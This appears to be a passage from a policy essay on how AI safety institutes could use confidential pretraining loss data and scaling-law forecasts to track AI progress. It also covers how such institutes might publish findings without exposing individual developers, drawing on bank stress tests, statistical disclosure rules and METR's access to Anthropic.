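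In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined the same experiments and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. Of the 46 tests that Gadre and colleagues had run, they found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, moved erratically, showed no trend, rose and then fell, or got worse.

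The two papers' findings are more compatible than their titles suggest. Gadre and colleagues kept only the tests on which at least one small model scored 10 percentage points above chance, which removed many of the irregular ones. They also averaged the results, so that errors on different tests could cancel out. They acknowledged that individual tests were hard to predict. An institute could therefore use loss to forecast a broad average of abilities, but AISI and CAISI mostly want to know about particular ones, such as finding software vulnerabilities.

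A simple formula from earlier research, which Gadre and colleagues discuss, helps explain the sudden jumps. If a model has to produce an answer of ℓ tokens exactly, and its average loss on those tokens is L, its chance of success is roughly

success = e^(−ℓL)

For a 200-token computer program, reducing the loss from 0.010 to 0.005 nats per token raises the chance of success from 14% to 37%. For a 2,000-token program, the chance stays below 0.01% after the same improvement. Scores on a test made up of long programs would therefore stay near zero for years and then rise quickly. The improvement on these tokens is a tenth of the 0.05-nat shortfall in the earlier example, and would be too small to notice in an average over all kinds of text.

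Lourie and colleagues found that changing the text used to measure loss could reverse a comparison between training datasets. When they measured loss on web pages, models trained on one dataset did better on CoQA, a question-answering test, than models with the same loss trained on another dataset. The order reversed when they measured loss on computer code. An institute that compared developers on one common text might therefore rank them differently if it had picked another.

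Second, a trend can disappear when the models' losses are too close together. One set of models showed no trend on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, but another set with a wider range of losses did. The losses of the largest commercial models may also be too close together. In the earlier example, a tenfold increase in compute from 10^25 FLOP lowers the loss by only 0.10 nats.

### Forecasting scores without loss

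An institute that only wants to forecast test scores may not need loss at all. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments at Apple with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They related accuracy Q directly to training compute C:

−ln Q = A/C^α

A and α differ between tests. If a model answers half the questions correctly and α is 0.2, ten times the compute raises its accuracy to 65%, and another tenfold increase raises it to 76%. For multiple-choice tests, Krajewski and colleagues first corrected the scores for lucky guesses.

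They fitted this formula to smaller models and forecast the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was about 2%, compared with 6% to 7% for methods that forecast loss first and then convert it into a score. The methods based on loss often fit the smaller models better, but their errors in forecasting loss grew when the loss was converted into a score. In a separate comparison on twelve tests, the direct formula's error averaged 4.7% and ranged from 0.6% on a set of science questions to 13% on a set of programming problems.

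This weakens the case for using loss to forecast abilities but doesn't remove it. The formula needs scores clearly above chance, which small models can't reach on hard tests, whereas even a tiny model has a measurable loss. Krajewski and colleagues also kept the training recipe and data mixture fixed, and their largest run used about 1/2,500 of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run. If a model scores below the direct forecast, loss data can show whether the problem began in pretraining.

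Loss on well-chosen text may be more useful than loss on general text. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models with nearly identical losses can differ considerably in their abilities. It proposes running each model once over expert-written solutions and ranking the models by their predictions. An institute could ask for the same measurement on, say, expert solutions to programming problems. The link between general loss and ability is also weak in language models trained on chemical structures. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026), larger models had steadily lower losses, but their performance on practical tasks varied widely.

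### What happens in post-training

A developer measures pretraining loss before post-training begins, so it does not reflect anything the model gains later. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate all kinds of text, including the mistakes. In reinforcement learning, during post-training, it attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. A model can become much better at mathematics this way without getting any better at predicting the next word of a web page.

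Loss can rise while a model improves. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) studied models trained first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. When the first stage ran long enough for held-out loss to rise, the rise was strongly correlated with better results after reinforcement learning.

Pretraining affects how much a model gains from reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with chess, because a program can check every move and small models can play reasonably well. The researchers pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, trained them on examples of chess reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Models with lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The rank correlation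 between loss and final performance, where 1 means a perfect match in order, rose from 0.93 with little reinforcement learning to 0.99 with a lot. Models that had seen more games also improved faster. A mathematics model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

These results support asking for a run table, which contains both the loss and the number of training tokens. But Shen and colleagues used one post-training recipe throughout, while companies change theirs from one generation to the next. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* found that even the same recipe can affect models very differently. Training on more examples improved a Mistral model's final results but made no difference to those of Qwen3 models. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026), a study of robot training, cites research in which language models with similar pretraining losses differed substantially after further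 training, and in which very long pretraining made the later results worse.

A more direct clue is how often the pretrained model succeeds when it gets several tries. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that models that solved more mathematics problems in repeated tries before reinforcement learning generally solved more afterwards. This suggests that an institute could test a checkpoint this way, with little compute, before the developer starts post-training. But the test would miss some gains. On hard chess puzzles, Shen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had previously given a probability of less than 5%.

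### Extra computing at the time of use

A developer can also improve a model's results without changing its weights, by letting it reason for longer before answering or by letting it try several times and keeping the best attempt. Because the weights don't change, the pretraining loss doesn't either.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of writing a working program, and a tester can run each program to see whether it works. With 16 independent tries, the chance that at least one works is

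1 − 0.8^16 = 97%

A model tends to repeat its mistakes, so extra attempts usually help less than they would if each attempt were independent. The gain also depends on pretraining. Krajewski and colleagues found that extra attempts reduced failures on programming problems faster for models trained with more compute. A higher score may mean that the developer improved the model, gave it more attempts, or both, so an institute should ask how much compute the model used per answer.

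### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and called it the company's largest model yet. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (OpenAI, 2025) described the model as a step forward in scaling up both pretraining and post-training, but GPT-4.5 did not reason before answering. GPT-5 followed in August and was better at many useful tasks, including coding, although it probably used less training compute.

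Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reversal mainly to the low cost of post-training. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch illustrates this with $200 million for pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million for post-training it. Around September 2024, researchers developed new ways to train models to reason, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. With Epoch's figures, tripling post-training would cost an extra $4 million, compared with an extra $400 million for pretraining.

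Epoch estimates that the new post-training methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute, but warns that this figure is rough, based on limited data, and varies by test. OpenAI could have applied the methods to GPT-4.5 or a larger model, but that would have required more experiments, more training problems and more time, and competitors were already ahead in coding. Epoch thinks OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

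A run table covering these two models would have shown the largest run getting smaller, even as OpenAI spent more on computing for research and development. Epoch AI estimates that this spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Its *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of the company's computing in 2024 went to experiments, which a table of large runs would leave out. An analyst who saw only the table might have mistaken the smaller run for a retreat from AI development.

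Overall progress also continued. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one scale. According to Epoch's figures from September 2026, GPT-5 scored 150 on the index, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, scored 167. The highest score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, a period that includes OpenAI's move to a smaller training run. The index cannot show how much of the rise came from pretraining, because it includes only the scores of finished models.

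Pretraining could also become more important again. Epoch cites an estimate that developers can increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, spending of $2 million would grow to $200 million in eight months, and post-training would no longer be a cheap alternative to pretraining. Epoch therefore expected OpenAI to use more training compute for GPT-6 than for GPT-4.5. Confidential records could show whether it did, and how much of the increase went to pretraining.

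### The late-2024 slowdown reports

In November 2024, Bloomberg, The Information and Reuters reported that several companies were disappointed with their newest large models. Company leaders denied that progress had stalled, but they published no data. Amodei was more cautious. In a podcast interview that Bloomberg quoted, he called scaling laws "empirical regularities" and said he would bet on them continuing but was not certain (extract in Willison, 2024).

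Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's Orion model, later released as GPT-4.5, improved less on its predecessor than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, according to Futurism's *The AGI bubble is bursting a little bit*. Loss data could have confirmed the smaller improvement and shown whether it was expected. According to Epoch, OpenAI had used roughly 100 times as much compute for each whole-number generation of GPT as for the one before, but only about 10 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4. In the earlier invented example, raising compute from 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP lowers the loss by 0.29 nats, and raising it from 10^25 to 10^26 lowers it by 0.10. The second gain is about a third of the first even though the scaling law holds perfectly.

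The Information reported that some OpenAI researchers saw no improvement in areas such as coding. Two people told Bloomberg that a lack of coding data was partly to blame, according to NDTV's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*. OpenAI was well placed to check this using its own code, which its staff have described as their best held-out text. If loss was higher than forecast on code but not on other text, a shortage of code would be a plausible explanation. If loss matched the forecast on both, the problem would more likely lie in post-training or in the coding tests.

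Three people told Bloomberg that a new version of Google's Gemini was not meeting internal expectations. Loss data could have confirmed or refuted this claim only if those expectations were predictions of the model's loss. If Google had hoped for higher test scores or a more popular product, the model could have fallen short even after a normal training run.

Loss data would have revealed little about why Anthropic delayed Claude 3.5 Opus. The data could have shown whether a pretraining run had finished and met its forecast, but a company may also hold back a successful model because it costs too much to run. Anthropic had removed a mention of the model from its website, which a spokesperson called a marketing decision.

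Bloomberg's broader claim was that the companies were getting diminishing returns from costly efforts. Loss data would almost certainly have supported this, since the scaling law predicts diminishing returns, but couldn't have shown whether the returns still justified the cost. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the 2010s had been the age of scaling and that everyone was now looking for the next thing. His claim was about the future, so only later training runs could test it.

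Evidence from after the release suggests that GPT-4.5 may have followed the trend and still been a disappointment. Mark Chen of OpenAI told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that the model performed as the company's trends predicted for the next tenfold increase in compute. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, an outside analysis by tmychow, supports his claim. It used eight Llama 3 models to estimate how test scores rise with compute, and found that GPT-4.5's scores matched or exceeded the prediction. The comparison is rough because it applies one company's trend to another company's model.

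But customers compare a model with its competitors, not with a trend line. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which would have been "a big disaster" for the company. A confidential check of the loss in late 2024 might therefore have refuted the claim that the scaling law had failed without refuting the reports of disappointment.

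### Rules based on pretraining scale

If developers can improve their models without larger pretraining runs, rules that depend on the size of those runs may stop working. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that this has begun to happen. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the 10^26 FLOP threshold in Biden's executive order and American export controls on chips are all based on the assumption that more training compute leads to more capable and more dangerous models.

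Governments have two advantages when AI progress depends on scaling up pretraining. Very large runs need scarce chips and a great deal of electricity, so few companies can carry them out and officials can find those that do. Scaling laws also give officials a rough idea of what the next model will be able to do. Caputo thinks both advantages will shrink if pretraining reaches what he calls the pretraining frontier, the highest level of ability that developers can reach with their resources by scaling up pretraining alone. Demand for training chips could then fall, more companies could afford to reach that level, and they would compete through methods that are harder to predict. AISI might not have enough staff to test all their models.

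Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 supports part of Caputo's argument, since a rule that ranked models by training compute would have put GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first. Legislators can partly adapt such rules. He doubted that the EU's wording would cover newer sources of ability unless officials stretched it, but the Commission's later guidelines count the compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data as training compute. A threshold for training compute still leaves out the compute a model uses to answer questions.

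Caputo also expects companies to look for new methods that scale, and notes that those with the most computing power would then keep their advantage. Epoch's prediction that post-training will soon be as expensive as pretraining also suggests that computing power will continue to matter. If so, compute would remain a useful target for regulation, even if pretraining accounted for a smaller share of it.

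Loss data could help governments find out whether larger pretraining runs are still reducing loss as developers forecast. If several developers met their forecasts at 10^26 FLOP and again at 10^27, abandoning rules based on pretraining would be premature. If several fell short but their models kept improving, officials would have reason to give more weight to capability tests and to the total computing that companies use. Without the data, a government may learn of such a shortfall only from press reports, as happened in 2024.

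The data would also help officials forecast spending. Caputo points out that scaling laws gave companies the confidence to invest billions, because they could estimate what a larger run would bring. An official with access to the same curve could estimate how likely the next run was to go ahead. In the earlier example, that run would cost $10 billion and lower the loss by 0.08 nats. But a shortfall would not necessarily reduce total spending, since OpenAI's spending on computing for research rose in the year it trained a smaller flagship model. It might instead change what companies buy. A large pretraining run needs many chips with fast connections between them, while a company can spread answering customers' questions over many sites. Such a change would matter to officials who plan electricity grids or set export controls.

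### What loss data would add to model tests

The tests that AISI and CAISI already run are better evidence than loss data of what a particular model can do, so an institute that has to decide whether a model is dangerous should test it.

Loss data could help explain why test results have changed. Suppose a new model does much better on AISI's cybersecurity tests than the last one. If its loss has fallen by 0.10 nats and its post-training has hardly changed, pretraining is the likely source of the gain, and another gain that large may require another large pretraining run. If the loss is the same, the gain probably came from post-training or extra computing during the test. The developer could then make similar gains within months using the same pretrained model, so AISI should test later versions more often.

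The data could also arrive earlier, especially if the developer submits its forecast before the run. That might help an institute decide when to schedule tests, but it would be unwise to skip a test because the forecast improvement looks small, given the irregular results that Lourie and colleagues found. Loss records also cover models that a developer never releases or gives to the institute. Unlike a test, loss has no maximum score for models to reach.

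To get these benefits, the institute should ask for three facts alongside the run table:

- how often the pretrained model solves each set of test problems in repeated tries;
- how much compute the developer spent on post-training;
- how much computing the finished model used for each answer in the tests.

The second and third are ordinary records, and a developer could produce the first in far less time than it takes to train a model. Together they would reveal more of the developer's strategy than the loss data alone, so they would need the same confidentiality. A developer that refused to provide them could still help the institute test the scaling law, but the institute could not reliably tell whether a change in loss had affected the finished model.

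## Reporting findings to the public

Only about five developers train the largest models, so almost any number an institute published about their losses would help one of them estimate a rival's result. The institute could avoid most of this leakage by publishing a single judgement about all the runs together, and releasing named results only after a fixed delay. Readers would then have to trust the institute about the evidence, so it matters who can edit or stop its reports. The White House reportedly stopped the US testing centre's public reports in June 2026.

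### Five forms of publication

Suppose three developers have shared their records. Developer A's largest run met its forecast exactly, B's missed it by 0.005 nats per token, and C's missed it by 0.025. The forecasts could be wrong by 0.03 nats, so even C's shortfall may be due to forecast error.

| Form | Example | What the public learns | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named result | "C's loss was 0.025 nats above forecast" | Which company fell short, and by how much | C's result, to rivals, investors and customers |
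| Anonymous range | "Shortfalls ranged from 0 to 0.025 nats" | The best and worst results | C's result, to anyone who can guess whose it is |
| Pooled judgement with a confidence level | "It is likely that no run fell short by more than 0.06 nats" | Whether there was a large shortfall | Very little, if there was none |
| Delayed release | The named results, two years later | Everything, but too late for some decisions | Old figures, which are less useful to rivals |
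| Classified briefing | A closed session with legislators | At most, that the briefing took place | All the results, to legislators and their staff |

If an institute names C when it publishes a result, C could lose investors and customers over a shortfall that is within the forecast error. An institute should therefore name a company only when its shortfall is clearly larger than that error.

Anonymity offers little protection in such a small group. If the institute published the range, A and B could each announce that their own run had gone well, and readers would identify C by elimination. The sharing agreements could forbid such announcements, but a company could still hint at its results.

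A judgement pooled across companies hides individual results, but readers need to know what its stated confidence means. British intelligence analysts use a fixed scale on which "likely" means a probability of 55% to 75%, and AISI could adopt it. Pooling works less well when the findings are bad, because a report that one of three companies' runs had failed would put all three companies under suspicion.

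Delaying publication protects a developer from rivals but may keep investors uninformed when they most need to know. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that securities rules restrict what the company can say until 14 December. If it published its pretraining losses after that date, shareholders could ask why the figures were missing from its prospectus. An institute should set its release date before it knows the results, so that nobody can time the release around a share sale.

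For loss data, legislators could receive an open report with the conclusion and a confidential annex with the figures behind it. In August 2026, five Democratic senators asked the administration for an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary, explaining its limits on access to advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Legislators who received only a secret briefing could not cite it to correct a misleading public statement.

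### Losses that developers have published themselves

OpenAI published its own pretraining losses on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but he considered shared safety measures more urgent. He wants developers to compare their models by log-perplexity (average loss per token) and to agree on limits they will not cross until they can monitor their models better.

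OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed snapshot of its internal code, starting with GPT-3.5, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics. Microsoft then reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model. The two companies' figures are directly comparable because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer and had OpenAI's permission to use its test text.

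A list of losses cannot show whether a scaling law has held. As thezvi observes, OpenAI's loss barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. This could reflect a slowdown or a decision to train smaller models. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer in that time, which may have distorted the comparison. A reader would need the compute and the forecast for each run to decide between these explanations. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) lists other weaknesses that OpenAI acknowledges, including that nobody knows the lowest achievable loss.

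Outsiders can't reproduce OpenAI's published loss figures because the code is private. With OpenAI's consent, AISI could compare the figures with the company's training logs and announce whether they match. A match would be an easy first finding for an institute to publish, because it would reveal nothing new to rivals.

OpenAI says it publishes to help developers agree on common limits. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the company complains that it makes sacrifices for safety without knowing whether other developers apply similar standards. An institute could also help with this by reporting whether every participant had stayed above an agreed loss.

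### How averages reveal individual results

The mean shortfall of A, B and C is 0.010 nats. If the institute publishes this figure, A can multiply it by three and subtract its own result:

3 × 0.010 − 0 = 0.030

A now knows that B's and C's shortfalls add up to 0.030 nats, but not how large each one is. A run can beat its forecast, so one might have missed by 0.050 while the other did 0.020 better than expected. If B told investors that its run had gone almost exactly to plan, A could attribute nearly all of the 0.030 to C.

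Publishing both the mean and the range would reveal all three values. The range gives the lowest as 0 and the highest as 0.025, and the mean implies a total of 0.030, so the remaining value must be 0.030 − 0.025 = 0.005.

Successive reports can leak information in the same way. Suppose that developer D joins the following year, and the institute publishes a new mean of 0.020 for the same three runs and D's. Anyone can calculate D's shortfall:

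4 × 0.020 − 3 × 0.010 = 0.050

Rounding the first mean to the nearest 0.01 nats would help limit what A learns. The true value could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.015, so A would learn only that B and C had a combined shortfall of between 0.015 and 0.045. Readers would lose very little, because the mean is already uncertain. If the three forecast errors are independent, averaging reduces an error of 0.03 only to about 0.03/√3 = 0.017 nats, so a mean of 0.010 is not evidence of a slowdown.

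Statistical agencies have rules to prevent published totals from revealing a single company's figures. Under a minimum-group rule, an agency publishes a total only if enough companies contributed to it, often at least three. With only two, each could subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's. Under a dominance rule, the agency withholds a total if one or two companies account for too much of it. Many agencies use a variant called the p-percent rule, which blocks publication if the second-largest contributor could estimate the largest contribution to within p per cent.

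The example passes a minimum-group rule of three but fails the other rules. C accounts for 83% of the total shortfall, and B can calculate C's exact result, 0.025, by subtracting its own 0.005 from the total of 0.030.

Dominance rules, which withhold a total when one contributor accounts for too much of it, work badly for shortfalls against forecasts. When an agency withholds a figure for oil sales, readers learn that one company is very large, which they probably knew. A withheld figure for shortfalls would suggest that one developer had done much worse than the rest. Percentages of the total also stop making sense when some runs beat their forecasts, because those runs have negative shortfalls. The institute should therefore decide whether to publish based on the number of participants, not on their results.

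Even a minimum-group rule is hard to apply with only five developers. If two refuse to take part, only three remain. If all five take part, the institute still can't publish a separate mean for the three that trained above 10^26 FLOP. Anyone could subtract those three from the overall total to get the total for the other two, and each of those two could then work out the other's result.

### Bank stress tests and energy statistics

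US bank stress tests are a precedent for naming companies. In May 2009 the Federal Reserve named the 19 largest bank holding companies and reported that ten of them together needed about $75 billion in extra capital. It now regularly uses confidential loan data to project large banks' losses in a hypothetical recession, then publishes each bank's result but not the data. *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, 2014) found that investors had largely guessed which banks were short of capital in 2009 but not by how much.

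An AI institute could copy the format of bank stress tests more easily than the conditions that made them work. Banks have to take part, and in 2009 the US government had promised capital to any bank that could not raise it privately, so a bad result was less likely to cause a collapse. AISI and CAISI cannot compel developers to take part, and nobody has promised to support a developer whose training run fails.

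The Federal Reserve has also published anonymous results. In June 2020 it studied how the pandemic might affect banks and reported a combined result for 34 of them. Their capital ratio would fall from 12.0% to between 7.7% and 9.5%, depending on how the economy recovered. No bank could have worked out another's result from that, but the risk would be much greater with five companies.

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) surveys companies about their production, stocks and sales, and publishes totals. In some tables it prints a "W" in place of a figure that might reveal one company's data. It doesn't do this for several of its petroleum surveys, and instead warns companies that a knowledgeable person may be able to estimate their figures, because a few large companies dominate some totals. An AI institute could give developers the same warning and publish an average anyway. But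 oil companies are legally required to answer the EIA's surveys, whereas a developer that disliked the warning could refuse to share its data with AISI or CAISI.

### What the three bodies have published

AISI and its US counterpart have published findings from privileged access to models, but none from training records. In late 2024 they jointly reported on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Those reports named the models and gave their scores.

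AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, mostly describes trends across more than 30 models AISI had tested since 2023. For example, models completed about half of AISI's apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. A report on loss could use the same format, but its trends would be based on only a few large training runs, whereas AISI has test scores from dozens of models.

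Developers publish some of AISI's findings in their own reports. Transformer points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's report on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This is a quick way to publish, but the developer decides what to include. If AISI found that a company's largest run had missed its forecast, the company would have little reason to mention it.

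CAISI's best-known assessment covered three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. It named the models and compared them unfavourably with American ones. The centre needed no confidential data from DeepSeek, because the company had released the models' weights. The assessment is therefore weak evidence of how the centre would report on an American company that had shared confidential data with it.

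The AI Office has mainly published rules and guidance, and is not known to have published a finding about a particular developer's training run. The EU AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models that pose systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. That list will name companies based partly on figures they submitted in confidence, but it won't include the figures.

### The June 2026 halt in the United States

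In June 2026, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out that month's executive order. This account comes from unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. The centre kept testing models internally. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, did not explain the instruction but replied that the entire administration was working closely on Trump's AI agenda and that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation.

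By the end of July, officials had finished drafting the framework that the order required, but the halt continued. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, according to the Associated Press. On 8 November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) covered the centre's informal reporting line to the White House. Critics of this arrangement told the Associated Press that officials might alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

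The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that Trump had formally set up a Super Intelligence Force and asked his science advisers for a report on risks. In October, a White House official cited poor coordination with the Commerce Department as a reason for bringing the centre's leadership closer. According to CNA, three of the centre's senior officials would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. If both accounts are right, one of the officials who stopped the reports now supervises the people who would write new ones.

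By early December there was no public sign that the administration had lifted the halt. The White House's newest deadlines concern the companies' own checks. Signatories of September's accord are to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and the committee that oversees their controls is to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). A developer worried about leaks might find it reassuring if an institute publishes nothing, but one that wanted CAISSI to confirm its results to investors could not count on the centre being allowed to publish them.

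Scale AI, a private partner, released its chemistry test in October, during the halt. An agreement on loss data could similarly let a university or nonprofit publish the result if the government declined to, provided the developer had agreed in advance.

### Control over the wording

A company can mislead readers without giving a false figure. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in an unpublished version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. An outside evaluator used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An institute could avoid this problem by giving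 its estimate with the error range.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, spent about 11 weeks studying whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's work. Its access is the closest known precedent for confidential sharing of loss data. Anthropic gave it measurements from pretraining, reinforcement learning and other internal work, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of its report. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement about this among METR's staff.

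Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report explains that METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

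Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing what drove the acceleration would help other companies go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His argument is weaker for hiding a loss shortfall, because a rival can't learn how to train a better model from knowing that someone else's run went badly.

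METR could also disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. Those in the upper two, including METR, can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly challenge a redaction if it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Reuters reported earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published.

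An institute should insist on at least METR's terms. It could give the developer ten working days to point out factual errors and confidential figures, and would then publish. If the developer disputed the conclusion, the institute could print the developer's objection alongside it. Bank regulation has a similar procedure. In August 2025 the Federal Reserve reduced Morgan Stanley's capital requirement from 5.1% to 4.3% after the bank objected, and announced the change publicly.

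A testing institute also needs protection from its own government. US law lets the head of the Energy Information Administration (EIA) publish statistical reports without any other official approving their substance. British rules let ministers see official statistics no more than 24 hours before publication, and statisticians decide the wording. CAISI has no comparable legal protection, and AISI's reports are not normally official statistics. Congress could add a clause like the EIA's to the pending bill that would write CAISI into law. Without such a clause, CAISI could publicly commit to a release date. Officials could still stop the report, but the public would see that the date had been missed.

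### Trusting a conclusion without its data

Much of the evidence in METR's study of Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, METR staff member Ajeya Cotra (2026) argued in a personal capacity that the field can't develop safety standards on the basis of opaque judgement. She considers plans to audit AI companies premature because the companies don't make structured claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute.

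Her objection has less force for a loss forecast, which is a structured claim. The developer predicts a number before the run and the institute measures the result. Outsiders can't see either number, but they can check much of the procedure:

- The institute can publish its program and the shortfall it will treat as important before it receives the data.
- It can run the program on public training records, such as Marin's, after adding artificial shortfalls to some of them. Anyone could repeat this test and see how large a shortfall the program misses.
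- It can publish the cryptographic hashes of the developers' forecasts. When it eventually releases the forecasts, readers can confirm that nobody has changed them.
- A second institute can analyse the records independently. If AISI and CAISSI reached the same conclusion, a political or analytical error at one of them would be a less likely explanation, although false data could mislead both.

For years, the Federal Reserve kept the details of its stress-test models secret, partly so that banks could not tailor their business to the test. Banking groups sued over this in 2024, and the next year the Federal Reserve proposed publishing the models. An AI institute has less reason to keep its method secret, because a developer that has already submitted its forecast and the data from its smaller runs gains little from knowing how the institute will do the calculation.

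Releasing pretraining loss data after two years would let the public judge the institute's record. In July 2010 Ireland's two largest banks passed a European stress test, and by November the country needed an international rescue, largely because of bank losses. For the 2011 test, regulators published thousands of figures for each bank so that outsiders could analyze them. An institute that expected similar scrutiny would have a reason not to overstate its confidence.

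Readers also need to know whether the redacted information matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states at the start that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. An institute should include a similar sentence and disclose any money or free computing it received from the companies. METR accepts no payment for its work but uses free access to the companies' models.

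### A model statement

For developers A, B and C, an institute could publish the following:

> We asked five developers for records of their largest pretraining run completed in 2026, and three agreed. It is likely (55% to 75% probability) that none of the three runs fell short of its forecast by more than 0.06 nats per token, the limit we announced in advance. The developers gave us the results of their smaller runs before the large ones began. We made our own forecasts from those results and measured the final losses on new text. Our forecasts could be wrong by 0.03 nats, which we have allowed for. Our main doubts are whether the scaling law is accurate at this scale and whether the developers reported every run. We cannot rule out a smaller slowdown, and a shortfall just below our limit could mean that about three-quarters of a run's compute brought no benefit. The finding does not cover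 the two developers that refused, larger runs, post-training or the usefulness of finished models. The developers checked this statement for confidential figures and asked us to remove two, neither of which affects our conclusion. No developer or government official outside the institute changed our wording. We will publish the results by name in January 2029.

The three-quarters figure comes from the invented scaling law used earlier, evaluated at 10^26 FLOP. It belongs in the statement because 0.06 nats sounds negligible, and many readers would otherwise take the finding as proof that pretraining was healthy.

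The institute should also write the unfavourable version before it sees the data, when neither the developers nor the government knows whom it would embarrass. If C had missed its forecast by 0.12 nats, the opening could say that at least one of the three runs had very probably fallen short by more than the limit, and that the institute did not yet know whether a fault in the run or a change in the scaling law had caused the shortfall.
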